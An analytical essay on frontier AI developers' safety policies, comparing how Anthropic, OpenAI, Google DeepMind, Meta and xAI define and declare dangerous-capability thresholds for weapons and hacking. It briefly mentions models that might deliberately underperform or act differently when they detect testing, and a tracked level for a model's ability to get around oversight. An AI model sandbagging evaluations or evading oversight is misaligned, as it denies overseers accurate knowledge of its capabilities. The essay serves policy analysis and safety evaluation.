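# Uneven declarations of dangerous AI capability: why some frontier developers report crossing their thresholds, others do not, and what that does to incentives

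## Danger thresholds in company safety policies

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Many publish safety policies in which they promise stronger protections once a model reaches a specified level of dangerous ability, such as being able to help an amateur build a biological weapon. This level is called a capability threshold. Each developer decides whether its own models have reached a threshold. A declaration is a developer's public statement that a model has reached a capability threshold, or that the developer cannot rule this out.

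Since May 2025 Anthropic (the maker of Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google DeepMind (Gemini) have all made declarations of dangerous capability. Meta, until it changed course in April 2026, released models of reportedly similar strength without making any, as have xAI (Elon Musk's AI company) and Chinese developers. The difference matters because a declaration brings obligations. If those obligations cost a company money or customers, candour puts it at a disadvantage, and that disadvantage may fall on the companies that look hardest for danger in their own products.

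METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed such policies in 2023, and Anthropic adopted the first one that year. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write their own, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with published policies as of December 2025, none of them Chinese. Nine of the twelve policies include capability thresholds.

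### The if-then structure

Under these policies, if a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the developer must take certain precautions before releasing it or, in the worst cases, before developing it further. To define these dangerous abilities, developers start from a threat model, meaning a plausible path from an AI model to a catastrophe. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which governs Google DeepMind's models, staff trace the main foreseeable paths to severe harm, then set the threshold at the minimal set of abilities a model would need to enable someone to follow one of them.

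OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the next steps most clearly. OpenAI runs automated tests on every covered model before release, and for each test it has set in advance a score that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. The biology tests cover five stages of making a weapon, from the idea to the weapon's release, and include questions on troubleshooting laboratory work. Staff compile the scores into a report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of OpenAI leaders. The committee can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold, or first ask for slower and more thorough evidence, which OpenAI calls "deep dives".

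If the committee finds that a model has crossed the threshold, it next considers safeguards, the measures against misuse, theft or unauthorised action by the model. Developers train the model to refuse dangerous requests and add classifiers, which are separate models that screen inputs and outputs and block dangerous content. They also limit who gets access and protect the model's weights (the numbers that make it up) from theft. The committee judges whether these safeguards reduce the risk enough, and OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects its recommendation.

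The company judges what the model can do and, separately, how much risk remains after safeguards. A declaration concerns only the first judgment. A developer can declare a threshold crossed and release the model the same day if it thinks the safeguards are good enough, so a declaration is not an admission that the product is unsafe. Because a declaration is about capability, testers try to measure the model with its protections off. OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses, using the best tools it has, because it worries that a user could find a way around the refusals.

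### Five thresholds for biological and chemical weapons

Biological and chemical weapons are the best basis for comparing the policies because all five developers address them. The other three documents are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* and xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026). "Uplift", a recurring term in all such documents, means the extra help a model gives someone attempting harm, compared with what they could do without it.

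| Policy | What a model must be able to do | Who decides | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | "Significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then deploy weapons that could do catastrophic damage | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Anthropic keeps up or strengthens its "ASL-3" protections: classifiers, access controls, hunts for ways round the safeguards, security for the weights |
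| OpenAI, version 2, April 2025 ("High" level) | Give novices, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known threats | The Safety Advisory Group recommends; OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects | Safeguards against misuse before outside release; tighter security |
| Google, version 3.1, April 2026 | Give low- to medium-resourced actors uplift, in reference scenarios, that adds expected harm "at severe scale" | An "appropriate governance function", not further identified | Safeguards, and a written case that the remaining risk is acceptable, before outside release; a recommended level of security |
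| Meta, version 2 ("High" level) | "Substantially contribute" to a threat scenario, for example one in which small groups of low or moderate skill master complex laboratory workflows | The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk | Release only once safeguards bring the risk down to "moderate or lower"; tighter access to the weights |
| xAI, June 2026 | No level of ability defined; the trigger is a user's prompt that shows intent to develop or use such weapons | Nobody named | Heightened safeguards for that request; release only if xAI judges the overall risk acceptable |

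OpenAI's version is the oldest of those with a date. OpenAI promised to revise it in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026).

Anthropic and OpenAI have the most similar definitions, since both describe a person with some scientific training but no special expertise. Anthropic's threshold requires that this person be able to deploy a weapon, while OpenAI's requires only that they be able to create a known threat. Google considers the person's resources instead of their schooling and bases its threshold on expected harm, which depends on how many people would try and how much damage they would do, as well as on the model's knowledge. Meta's threshold depends on whether the model contributes to a scenario. Its earlier policy, in the wording that METR reproduces, required that a model "uniquely enable" one, which is far harder to meet because a model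 hardly enables anything uniquely if a rival's product would have worked as well.

xAI is the exception. Its policy refers to thresholds and "risk tiers" but defines neither, and it no longer includes the numerical limits on test results that were in the earlier version. A safeguard that responds to what a user appears to want may work well, but it doesn't set a level of capability that a model could reach, so the company has nothing definite to declare.

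None of the other four puts a number on how much help counts as "significant", "meaningful" or "substantial". Two honest committees could apply the same wording to the same test results and disagree, and the wording also differs between companies. Some of the unevenness in declarations could therefore arise even if the companies were equally candid and their models equally capable.

The definitions do agree on one point that a reader might not expect. OpenAI measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021, and Google against a world without generative AI. Meta restricts its policy to outcomes that nobody could bring about "without access to general-purpose AI". On paper, then, it is no defence to say that another company's model already gives the same help. (Rivals' models do come in afterwards, when a company decides how strong its safeguards must be, through clauses that let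 it take competitors' conduct into account.)

Several of the policies have another level above these. Anthropic's concerns weapons with consequences on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. A model reaches it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of a specialist whose expertise perhaps a few hundred people in the world share. OpenAI's "Critical" level covers a model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that can carry out the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention. At that point the framework commits OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Google has instead added a lower level, for help that could lead to significant but not severe harm.

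### Dangers that only some policies cover

Outside biology and chemistry, the policies differ much more. Anthropic has four thresholds: help with known chemical or biological weapons, help with novel ones, misaligned AI (systems that pursue aims their makers did not intend) in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research. None covers cyberattacks, although METR listed cyber operations among the dangers covered by an earlier version of the policy. OpenAI has two levels for cyberattacks. A model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human guidance. Google has one cyber threshold. Meta has several cyber scenarios, including one in which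 a model finds and exploits flaws in popular software that would take a team of human experts a month or more to find.

A model that was exceptional only at hacking would therefore cross one of OpenAI's thresholds but none in Anthropic's policy. Anthropic limits that policy to the catastrophic risks it ranks highest and deals with others elsewhere, for example in its rules for users, so it can have cyber safeguards without a cyber threshold. Comparing companies by their number of declarations partly measures how many thresholds each one set.

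Companies can set very different thresholds for the same danger. OpenAI and Anthropic both have thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research. A model meets OpenAI's High level once it is worth as much to the company as giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, with 2024 as the baseline. Anthropic's single threshold is met when models could replace its entire research and engineering staff at competitive cost, or when the pace of AI progress doubles and automation plausibly contributed a good deal to the doubling. A model could meet OpenAI's threshold months or years before Anthropic's, depending on how fast AI progresses.

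Google and xAI both include manipulation of people's beliefs and behaviour as a risk category, though Google calls its threshold exploratory. OpenAI removed persuasion from its *Preparedness Framework* in 2025 but covers it in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second document written to meet Californian and European legal requirements. The two documents also use different scales of harm. The *Preparedness Framework* defines "severe" harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The *Frontier Governance Framework* includes risks of more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

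### Why the results are ambiguous

This discretion would matter little if the threshold were precise and the test were good. But the abilities in question are hard to test, and the available methods fail in opposite ways.

Quick tests are mostly questions and simulated tasks that a computer can mark. A low score is informative, because a model that cannot explain why a laboratory procedure failed is unlikely to coach a beginner through it. A high score is much weaker evidence, because a beginner may need more than correct answers. They may also lack manual skill, materials and the sense to ask the right question. Once models get nearly everything right, the test is saturated and can no longer distinguish a model that could guide a beginner through the whole process from one that only knows the textbook material. OpenAI acknowledges that some evaluations can help rule out a threshold, but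 that passing them does not show a model has reached it.

The direct method is to recruit beginners, give some of them the model and the rest only ordinary resources, and compare how far each group gets in the laboratory. OpenAI counts these "wet lab" studies among its deep dives and describes them as resource-intensive. They need volunteers, supervision and possibly months of bench work, so the model may have a successor before the results are in. Even a finished study measures only performance on a stand-in task, because volunteers cannot ethically be asked to make a real weapon. OpenAI cites its increasingly frequent releases as a reason to rely on automated tests, which it checks with occasional deeper studies. This is a sensible compromise, but it means that the decision about any particular model will often rest on automated tests, which are weaker evidence.

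Developers also have reason to distrust a reassuring result. OpenAI treats the ability its testers draw out of a model as a lower bound, because users may later find better tools and techniques. Google warns that outsiders may put far more effort into drawing out dangerous abilities than the company put into assessing them. OpenAI and Meta both say they watch for the possibility that a model is underperforming on purpose, or behaving differently because it has worked out that it is being tested.

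When a model scores high on quick tests and no better test is available, a company can make a precautionary declaration. It announces that it cannot rule out that the model has reached the threshold, without finding that it has, and applies the safeguards anyway. OpenAI reports having done this with some models "out of an abundance of caution", which suggests a choice more than a duty. A definite finding sometimes follows. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, made a precautionary declaration about a forthcoming model named Astra, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published 25 days later, reported that the model had reached the threshold.

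The policies also let a company weigh all its evidence and conclude that a model falls short of the threshold. Google sets alert thresholds, which are early-warning levels below the capability threshold. When a model reaches one, staff assess how close it is to the capability threshold. If they judge that it is still far off and the risk is acceptable, they may move the alert threshold. Google says its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis". Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations will settle whether a model has crossed a threshold, and Meta has no fixed set of evaluations. I would not read bad faith into this, and the science is immature, but everyone the policies identify as a decision-maker works for the company whose model is being tested.

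### The argument

The complaint about uneven declarations is easiest to examine as an argument with four premises.

1. The models that came without a declaration were about as capable, in the dangerous respects, as the models that came with one.
2. Declaring is costly. It commits the developer to safeguards that take money and time, and that may turn away customers.
3. Silence is not costly, or costs much less. Customers, investors and governments do not penalise a developer for it.
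4. Rivals therefore have reason to find their own thresholds unmet.

If all four are true, the system penalises the honesty it depends on. But they rest on different kinds of evidence, and any of them could be false. The undeclared models may simply have been weaker, in which case their developers were right not to declare them and there is no unfairness to explain. Observers may assume the worst of a company that reports nothing, in which case silence also harms the company, perhaps more than declaring would. Safeguards may also cost so little, or corporate customers may value them so much, that a declaration does a developer no commercial harm.

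The premise about rivals can hold without anyone lying. When the results are ambiguous and the threshold depends on an undefined adjective, a committee facing a launch date can defend either answer, and a mild preference is enough to decide which one it gives.

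## What counts as declaring a threshold: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each released a model with a warning that it might help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Each company said it could not be sure its model was below a capability threshold, but none said its model had reached one. Google later concluded that its model had been below the threshold.

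What a developer says about a threshold can take four positions, listed here from the most reassuring to the least.

| Position | What the developer asserts | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ruled out | The model is below the threshold | OpenAI's o3 (April 2025, every category); Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025, weapons); Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025, weapons) |
| Alert threshold reached | The model is below the threshold but near enough to need closer watching | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro (cyberattacks) |
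| Cannot be ruled out | The evidence does not settle the matter, and the developer applies the safeguards anyway | Claude Opus 4 (May 2025), ChatGPT agent (July 2025) and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (August 2025), all for weapons |
| Reached | The model has the dangerous ability | OpenAI's Astra (September 2026, cyberattacks) |

Only Google uses alert thresholds, which it sets below its capability thresholds, or "critical capability levels" (CCLs). An alert alone is not a declaration, because Google can report one and state in the same table that the model has not reached the CCL. *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) also gives a formal label to the next step above an alert, "cannot rule out being at the CCL". Google uses this label when its tests and threat models don't settle whether the model has reached the CCL, and then applies safeguards accordingly.

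### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with a set of protections it calls ASL-3. It had released every earlier model under a weaker set, ASL-2. Its policy tied ASL-3 to an earlier version of its weapons threshold, which also covered radiological and nuclear weapons, according to the text quoted in Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). On launch day Anthropic announced that it had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 needed the ASL-3 protections. It might remove them if further testing showed that the model was below the threshold.

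Anthropic presented this as a choice, since its policy let it apply a higher standard than it was sure a model needed. But according to the same announcement, Anthropic had to apply the stronger protections if a model had reached the threshold or if it had not determined that the model was sufficiently far below. Read literally, this leaves a company no choice when it cannot rule out that a model has reached the threshold, so the step was less voluntary than the word "precautionary" suggests.

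The most direct evidence came from a trial with human participants, which Anthropic describes in the model's system card (the report on tests and safeguards published with a model). Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while the others could also use a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The average score was 25% for the internet-only group, 42% for the group using Claude Sonnet 4 (launched alongside Opus 4), and 63% for the group using Opus 4.

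Anthropic had worked out beforehand that the risk would stay acceptable if a model multiplied the score by 2.8 or less, and that a factor of 5 would signal significant additional risk. Opus 4 multiplied it by 2.53. Anthropic still judged the result too close to rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, and the arithmetic supports that judgment. With a control score of 25%, a factor of 2.8 means a score of 70%, only seven points above the Opus 4 group's average, and the card gives a margin of 13 points either way on that average. With so few participants, one or two better plans might have raised the factor above 2.8.

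The upper line is harder to defend. Five times the control group's 25% is 125%, so no model could have reached it in this trial. (Anthropic had an alternative criterion, a "raw uplift" of 0.8.) A good plan on paper is also not enough to make a weapon. Every participant made at least one critical error, and Anthropic calls text-based trials much weaker proxies for the real thing. Still, the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers that July and found that only Anthropic had reported a trial of this kind.

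The other biology tests pointed in different directions.

| Test | Result that would cause concern | Claude Opus 4 | Other Claude models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon plans by human participants | 2.8 times the control score is the limit of acceptable risk | 2.53 times | Sonnet 3.7: 1.53; Sonnet 4: 1.70 |
| First long virology task | Above 80%; below 50% rules the threshold out | 83% | Sonnet 4: 55% |
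| Second long virology task | Same | 72% | Sonnet 4: 63.5% |
| Weapons knowledge, 33 questions | Matches or beats experts on more than 80% | 17 of 33 | Sonnet 3.7: 18 of 33 |
| Virology questions with images | Matches the experts' average, 22.1% | Above it | Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 also above it |
| Laboratory skills, four question sets | Human level on all four | Human level on three | Sonnet 4 close to human level |
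| DNA designs that evade screening by suppliers | A complete, workable design that evades several screening methods | Failed | All failed |

Opus 4 passed the level Anthropic had set on two of these tests. One of those results is weak evidence, because Sonnet 3.7 had also passed that test and Anthropic had ruled out the threshold for that model. Opus 4 did slightly worse than its predecessor on weapons knowledge, although Anthropic distrusts that test because people grade it by hand. The case for concern therefore rested mostly on the first virology task, the near miss in the human trial, and the opinions of specialists who had spent days questioning the model. Deloitte's staff saw substantially increased risk in some parts of the path to a weapon, along with errors that would have stopped many attackers. Some outside testers told Anthropic that Opus 4 performed qualitatively differently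 from any model they had tested before.

Anthropic's decision on Sonnet 4 depended heavily on judgement, because it could not be settled by the test scores alone. The model scored between 50% and 80% on both virology tasks, a range that requires further evaluation under Anthropic's own scheme. The company ruled out that the model had crossed the threshold and released it under the ordinary protections, citing its weaker results in the human trial and with the specialists. That is a reasonable reading of the evidence.

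All of this evidence concerned biology. Anthropic ran no chemical tests of its own, relying on analysis by British and American government institutes, and it left nuclear and radiological testing to an agency of the US Department of Energy, whose results it does not publish. Quick tests were also losing their value across the industry. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, by the research institute Epoch AI, found that models had rapidly approached perfect scores on most published multiple-choice tests of biological risk, except the image-based virology test. Anthropic already regarded that test as saturated because its models had outscored the experts.

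### ChatGPT agent and o3

On 17 July 2025 OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks for a user. OpenAI wrote in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it would treat the launch as High in biology and chemistry, although it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Like Anthropic's declaration, this one was precautionary. Three months earlier, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group had found that o3, a model from the same family, did not reach High in any category.

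If the declaration tracked a jump in ability, the two models' scores should differ. On most tests they barely did.

| Test | ChatGPT agent compared with o3 |
|---|---|
| Long questions on five stages of making a biological weapon | Both above 20% at every stage |
| Troubleshooting virology experiments, 350 questions | Agent no higher than earlier models; even the older GPT-4o beat the human average of 40% |
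| Correcting laboratory protocols, 108 questions | Agent scored highest, but below the median expert's 42% |
| Hands-on knowledge that is hard to find in print | All models above 63%, the mark of a PhD expert at the 80th percentile; none above 80%, the experts' consensus score |
| 15 hard virology questions | Both failed |
| 10 biology questions that depend on searching the literature | Agent answered 4; o3 averaged 1.5 |

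The clearest gain, in the last row, is on ten questions that SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tested the agent for OpenAI, chose partly because o3 usually got them wrong. Any other model will tend to look better than o3 on a set chosen that way. SecureBio's testers also found the agent better at combining many sources, citing obscure publications and handling several linked requests in a single exchange, abilities they thought would be particularly useful to someone planning harm. They put it at roughly o3's level on tasks that did not depend on searching.

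Seven specialists then spent three to five hours each with a version of the agent that does not refuse. They rated its success on the tasks they tried at an average of 7.7 out of 10. They saw substantial uplift, especially for graduate students and for researchers from other fields who already had laboratory experience. They thought an undergraduate would still need practical skill and critical judgement, and that the model's mistakes could set even a semi-experienced person back by months. OpenAI's strongest evidence was therefore about people more skilled than the novices its threshold describes.

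OpenAI regarded its earlier models as already "on the cusp" of High, and it argued that several small improvements can add up to a crossing without any single jump. This is a good argument, because a company that compares each model only with the one before it could keep finding "no significant change" until its models were far beyond the threshold. But the argument applies almost as well to o3. If o3 was on the cusp in April, the line between it and the agent reflects when OpenAI decided to stop waiting, and the tests give little reason to draw it exactly there. OpenAI had even published a score of 43% for o3 on the protocol test, above the median expert, and lowered it later after further work to remove answers that the model could have found online.

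Anthropic and OpenAI thus used the same wording for different situations. Anthropic saw a large difference between Opus 4 and its predecessor but could not tell whether it was large enough to cross the threshold, while OpenAI saw a small difference and worried that such differences were adding up.

### Gemini 2.5 Deep Think

Google's case dates from August 2025 and concerns Deep Think, a version of Gemini 2.5 that works on several lines of reasoning at once. The summary of the *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) states that the model has reached the alert threshold for weapons of mass destruction, and that Google needs more evaluation to determine whether it has reached the critical level. That wording alone would place Deep Think one position below Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent.

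The card goes further in its section on safeguards, where Google writes that it "cannot rule out" that Deep Think has reached the critical level and says it launched the model with extra protections for this reason. An internal council reviewed a written safety case before release, and the weights already had the security that Google's framework recommended for a model at the critical level. At launch, then, Deep Think belongs with the other two models, because Google made the same declaration, though under a milder headline.

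Google gave less numerical evidence for its Deep Think alert. Eight internal and seven external experts worked through attack scenarios from the position of someone with few resources. They estimated how much the model would raise an attacker's chance of success and how much time it would save, and judged the uplift over web searches to be substantial in some parts of the process. Google names their assessment and the model's general capabilities as the main reason for the alert. It did not publish the estimates, and it withheld the scenarios to prevent misuse. Deep Think also beat earlier Gemini models on every multiple-choice test of biology and chemistry that Google reported. Outside testers found a mixture of usable technical detail and mistakes that only an expert would notice, which matters because the critical level was about people who are not experts.

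In its November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google announced that further analysis had confirmed that Deep Think was below the critical level. Anthropic had reserved the right to do the same. Google gave the result in one sentence and did not describe the analysis.

In between, the definition had changed. When Google tested Deep Think, the critical level covered significant assistance to a "low-resourced actor" that substantially increased their ability to cause mass casualties. The version introduced in September 2025 requires uplift that adds expected harm at a severe scale. Google DeepMind (2025) described the revision as sharpening the definitions to single out the threats that need the most rigorous governance. Under the new framework Gemini 3 Pro did not reach even the alert threshold for weapons, although it outscored Deep Think on questions about laboratory work. (On virology troubleshooting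 the two were statistically indistinguishable.)

Google may well have been right to downgrade its assessment. By November it had better evidence than multiple-choice scores, including preliminary results from a laboratory trial by Panoplia Laboratories. The trial compared novices who had language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, with novices who had only the internet. Experts who probed Gemini 3 Pro found that it mostly saved time, and outside testers rated its value to less trained users as minimal and sometimes negative. But Google changed its definition and improved its evidence in the same few months, so outsiders cannot tell how much each change contributed to the downgrade. Google kept protections against weapons misuse on Gemini 3 Pro as a precaution, without declaring that the model had reached a threshold.

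### Google's tracked levels and the July 2026 statement

The lower level for weapons that Google added in April 2026 is one of its two Tracked Capability Levels. The other covers stealth and situational awareness (a model's ability to get around oversight and to work out the circumstances in which it is running). There is no tracked level for cyberattacks. Under version 3.1 of its framework, Google must put safeguards in place and assess the remaining risk before it releases a model at the tracked level for weapons, but it does not have to write the safety case that a critical level requires.

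Tracked levels complicate the four positions because they also oblige Google to act, so they are capability thresholds in substance. Google could report that a model had reached a tracked level and still truthfully say that none had reached a critical level. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the tracked levels an improvement but criticises the framework for still relying on internal judgement with limited outside accountability.

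Three months later Helen King, Google DeepMind's vice president of responsibility, told the news site Axios that Google would not launch a model that was reaching a critical level without appropriate safeguards. In Axios' paraphrase, she also said that "that threshold has not yet been reached" (*Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons*). This most naturally means that no Gemini model had reached a critical level, but it could also mean only that Google had never had a model at a critical level without the safeguards to match. Neither reading covers the tracked levels.

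Google's framework also allows the company to skip the full assessment for low-risk releases, such as those to a small number of trusted testers, if it judges the remaining risk acceptable. People outside Google may therefore have access to models that haven't been fully assessed. Axios reported that Google was widening access for researchers, governments and biosecurity partners as trusted testers.

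King's statement also came before Gemini 4 Argon, which Google assessed in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026). The report considers the critical and tracked levels for weapons separately, and examines whether the model recognised tests and deliberately underperformed. Google found no significant acceleration of AI research from end to end, though AI was taking over some components of the work. That is consistent with King's position on AI research, but her assurance about earlier models cannot show whether the new one has reached either level for weapons.

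### Later findings on biology and hacking

Anthropic's later models are stronger in biology, but their test results do not make it much easier to judge whether they cross a threshold. *Section 2*, an outside summary of Anthropic's tests on Claude Mythos Preview, reports a trial in which people planned virology work with and without AI. Average scores ran from 0.27 for the control group to 0.68 for people using Mythos Preview as an agent. That is about 2.5 times the control score, almost exactly the same ratio as in the Opus 4 trial. The two trials set different tasks, so the similar ratios do not show that progress had stopped. A ratio is also a poor measure of progress when the control group already earns a quarter of the marks. The number of critical errors was more informative, averaging 4.3 for people using Mythos Preview and 6.6 for people using the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. Like Opus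 4, Mythos Preview could produce a DNA design that was workable or one that evaded screening, but not reliably both.

Under the policy Anthropic rewrote in February 2026, the ASL-3 protections continue for models at the threshold for known weapons. Whether a new model meets that threshold therefore need not change anything customers would notice, whereas Anthropic's decision to turn the protections on for Opus 4 depended on that question.

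OpenAI's cybersecurity ratings rose quickly. In July 2025 it found ChatGPT agent comparable to o3 and below High. Even with a rough plan to follow, both models could complete an attack on a simulated online retailer's network only when OpenAI supplied part of the code. In February 2026 OpenAI gave a model its first High rating for cyberattacks, and by September it had found that Astra reached Critical.

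Google's findings on cyberattack capability barely changed over a similar period. It reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro, Deep Think and Gemini 3 Pro had each reached the alert threshold but not the critical level, and ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a record kept by a site that tracks company documents, gives the same result for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The finding stayed the same even though scores rose sharply on the hard challenges in Google's main test of hacking skills, where Deep Think solved 4 of 12 in August 2025 and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 in November. By then Google had added a second version of the test, and Gemini 3 Pro solved none of its 13 challenges from start to finish. If the second version is closer to a real attack, Google had good reason not to change its finding.

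So the three companies did not declare the same thing. On weapons, Anthropic left open whether Opus 4 had crossed its threshold, OpenAI treated a small advance over o3 as enough to act on, and Google withdrew its doubt about Deep Think within four months. Only OpenAI has stated outright that a model has a dangerous ability, and that finding concerned Astra's ability to hack. But the burden on a developer begins before it confirms a crossing. All three companies applied the stronger safeguards as soon as they could not rule out that a model had reached a threshold, so a developer that wants to avoid those safeguards has to be able to say that its model is below the threshold.

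## What counts as not declaring: Meta, xAI and Chinese developers

A developer may make no declaration because its model is below every threshold, because it never tested for the danger, or because it ran tests and kept the results private. Its policy may also contain no capability level that a model could reach, so even an alarming score would lead to no finding. Outsiders can't tell which of these four explanations applies from the missing declaration alone, and only a reasoned judgement that the model falls short of the thresholds is grounds for reassurance.

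| Kind of silence | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No test | Any measurement of the model | Grok 4, nuclear and radiological weapons (August 2025) |
| Tests without published results | Evidence that outsiders can check | Grok 4, all dangers, at its launch (July 2025) |
| No capability level | A standard that would turn a score into a finding | Grok 4 and Grok 4.20, biology |
| Judged below the threshold | Nothing, if the developer publishes its evidence | Muse Spark, cyberattacks (April 2026) |

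A company can be silent in several of these ways at once, because it assesses each danger separately.

### Dangers left untested

xAI did not test whether Grok 4 could help with nuclear or radiological weapons. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) gives the company's reasons: governments restrict the relevant information, so models are unlikely to have learned it, and they watch the raw materials closely. This is plausible, but it is an argument about governments and uranium more than about Grok 4. It would come out the same for a far more capable model, at least until a model could work out the restricted information for itself, and xAI would need a test to notice that this had happened.

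Meta left a smaller gap in its assessment of Muse Spark, the model it released in April 2026. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* distinguishes weapons of low or medium impact, weapons as dangerous as known agents, and biological weapons with new capabilities. Meta postponed a full assessment of the last category because Muse Spark was available only through its own products, though it thought the model "may show similar risks" in that category. In July, Meta let outside developers build the next version, Muse Spark 1.1, into their own software. Its stated finding for that version again covered only weapons no more dangerous than known agents.

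### Grok 4: tests without results

xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card. Dan Hendrycks, a director of the Center for AI Safety who advises xAI, denied that the company had skipped safety testing. According to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, he said xAI had run tests for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. xAI did not answer Nolan's questions about whether a system card existed. At the Seoul summit the year before, it had promised to disclose its models' capabilities and to be transparent about its risk assessments.

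Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wondered publicly which tests xAI had run, whether it had run them properly, and whether the results would seem to call for more safeguards. Marks works for a competitor, but the questions were fair. Hendrycks' statement showed that somebody had looked, and it was compatible with any result at all. (OpenAI and Google had also released models before their system cards that year, so xAI was not alone in being late.)

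xAI eventually published results in a model card dated 20 August, and the biology scores were high. On a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, where human experts average 22.1%, Grok 4 scored 60% in the developer version and 71% in the consumer version. xAI used only the questions without images, so the experts' average may not cover exactly the same questions. On a test of finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, the two versions scored 47% and 44%, against the experts' 38.4%. xAI ran these tests with safeguards off. It named biology as its area of highest concern and concluded that Grok 4 presented a low overall risk with safeguards on.

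Both statements can be true because the second takes the safeguards into account. But xAI skipped the intermediate step of deciding whether the ability had reached a defined level.

I would not conclude that Grok 4 had crossed Anthropic's or OpenAI's threshold. Anthropic had concluded that Claude Sonnet 3.7, which also beat the virology experts, did not cross its own threshold. xAI's biology evidence came only from question sets, with no trial of human participants and no specialists working through an attack, so a committee would have had little evidence to judge by.

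xAI nevertheless acted much as a declaring company would. Because of the biology scores it added filters for questions about biological weapons to all its products, and it did the same for chemical weapons. That amounts to most of a precautionary declaration, without the public statement that the model might have reached a dangerous level.

### Why a limit on answers cannot produce a capability finding

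xAI published its risk management framework with the same date as the card. For biological and chemical weapons, xAI (2025) set one numerical condition for releasing a model: it must answer fewer than 1 in 20 "restricted" queries, drawn from a set that xAI built with SecureBio. The restrictions cover five steps towards a weapon, among them planning, getting round controls on supplies, and laboratory methods. xAI also listed the public tests it used to measure dangerous knowledge, including the virology test, but it attached no limit to any of them. It planned to add more thresholds later.

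The answer rate depends on both the model and its safeguards, so it can fall while the model becomes more dangerous. A model with only school-level knowledge of chemistry and no filters would answer every restricted query, mostly wrongly, and fail the condition. A model that could coach a beginner through every stage of making a weapon would pass if a filter blocked 96% of the queries. The condition is a reasonable test of the filter, but it does not measure the capability of the model behind it.

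A model that fails this test has inadequate safeguards, which xAI can fix by improving the filter. No score could lead xAI to find that a model had reached a dangerous level of ability, so xAI could follow its policy fully for years without having anything to declare.

The limit also stays the same as models improve, even though a more capable model's answers to restricted queries can do more harm. If a model answers exactly 1 in 20 restricted queries, and each query is independent, someone who asks 20 of them has about a 64% chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.95²⁰). This figure is only an illustration, because real queries are not independent. A filter that catches a topic once will usually catch it again.

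An advantage of xAI's approach is that its safeguards don't depend on a committee agreeing that a model has crossed a line, a decision that can be slow and uncertain, as the Anthropic and OpenAI cases showed. A developer could combine the two approaches by setting a fixed limit on answers for every model and making it stricter at a set capability level.

xAI's framework did contain something close to a capability threshold for cyberattacks. Outside testers had found xAI's models less able than a human professional at realistic attacks that required finding and combining many flaws, so xAI relied on its basic policy of refusing clearly criminal requests and promised to reassess the risk for future models. xAI thus judged its models to be below a standard, but it did not specify what it would do once a model matched the professional.

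### Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.6

xAI's current framework contains neither this limit nor a capability level. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), from April of that year, refers to safeguards "appropriate for its capability threshold", but xAI does not identify the threshold anywhere in the card. It does give scores, again without safeguards.

| Test | Grok 4 | Grok 4.20 | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
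| Virology troubleshooting | 55% | 54% | 22% |
| Dual-use biology knowledge | 87% | 91% | 61% |
| Dual-use chemistry knowledge | 83% | 90% | 43% |
| Laboratory protocols | 76% | 79% | 79% |
| Reading figures in biology papers | 29% | 66% | 77% |
| Genetic cloning problems | 45% | 67% | 60% |
| Hacking challenges (Cybench) | 43% | 53% | none given |

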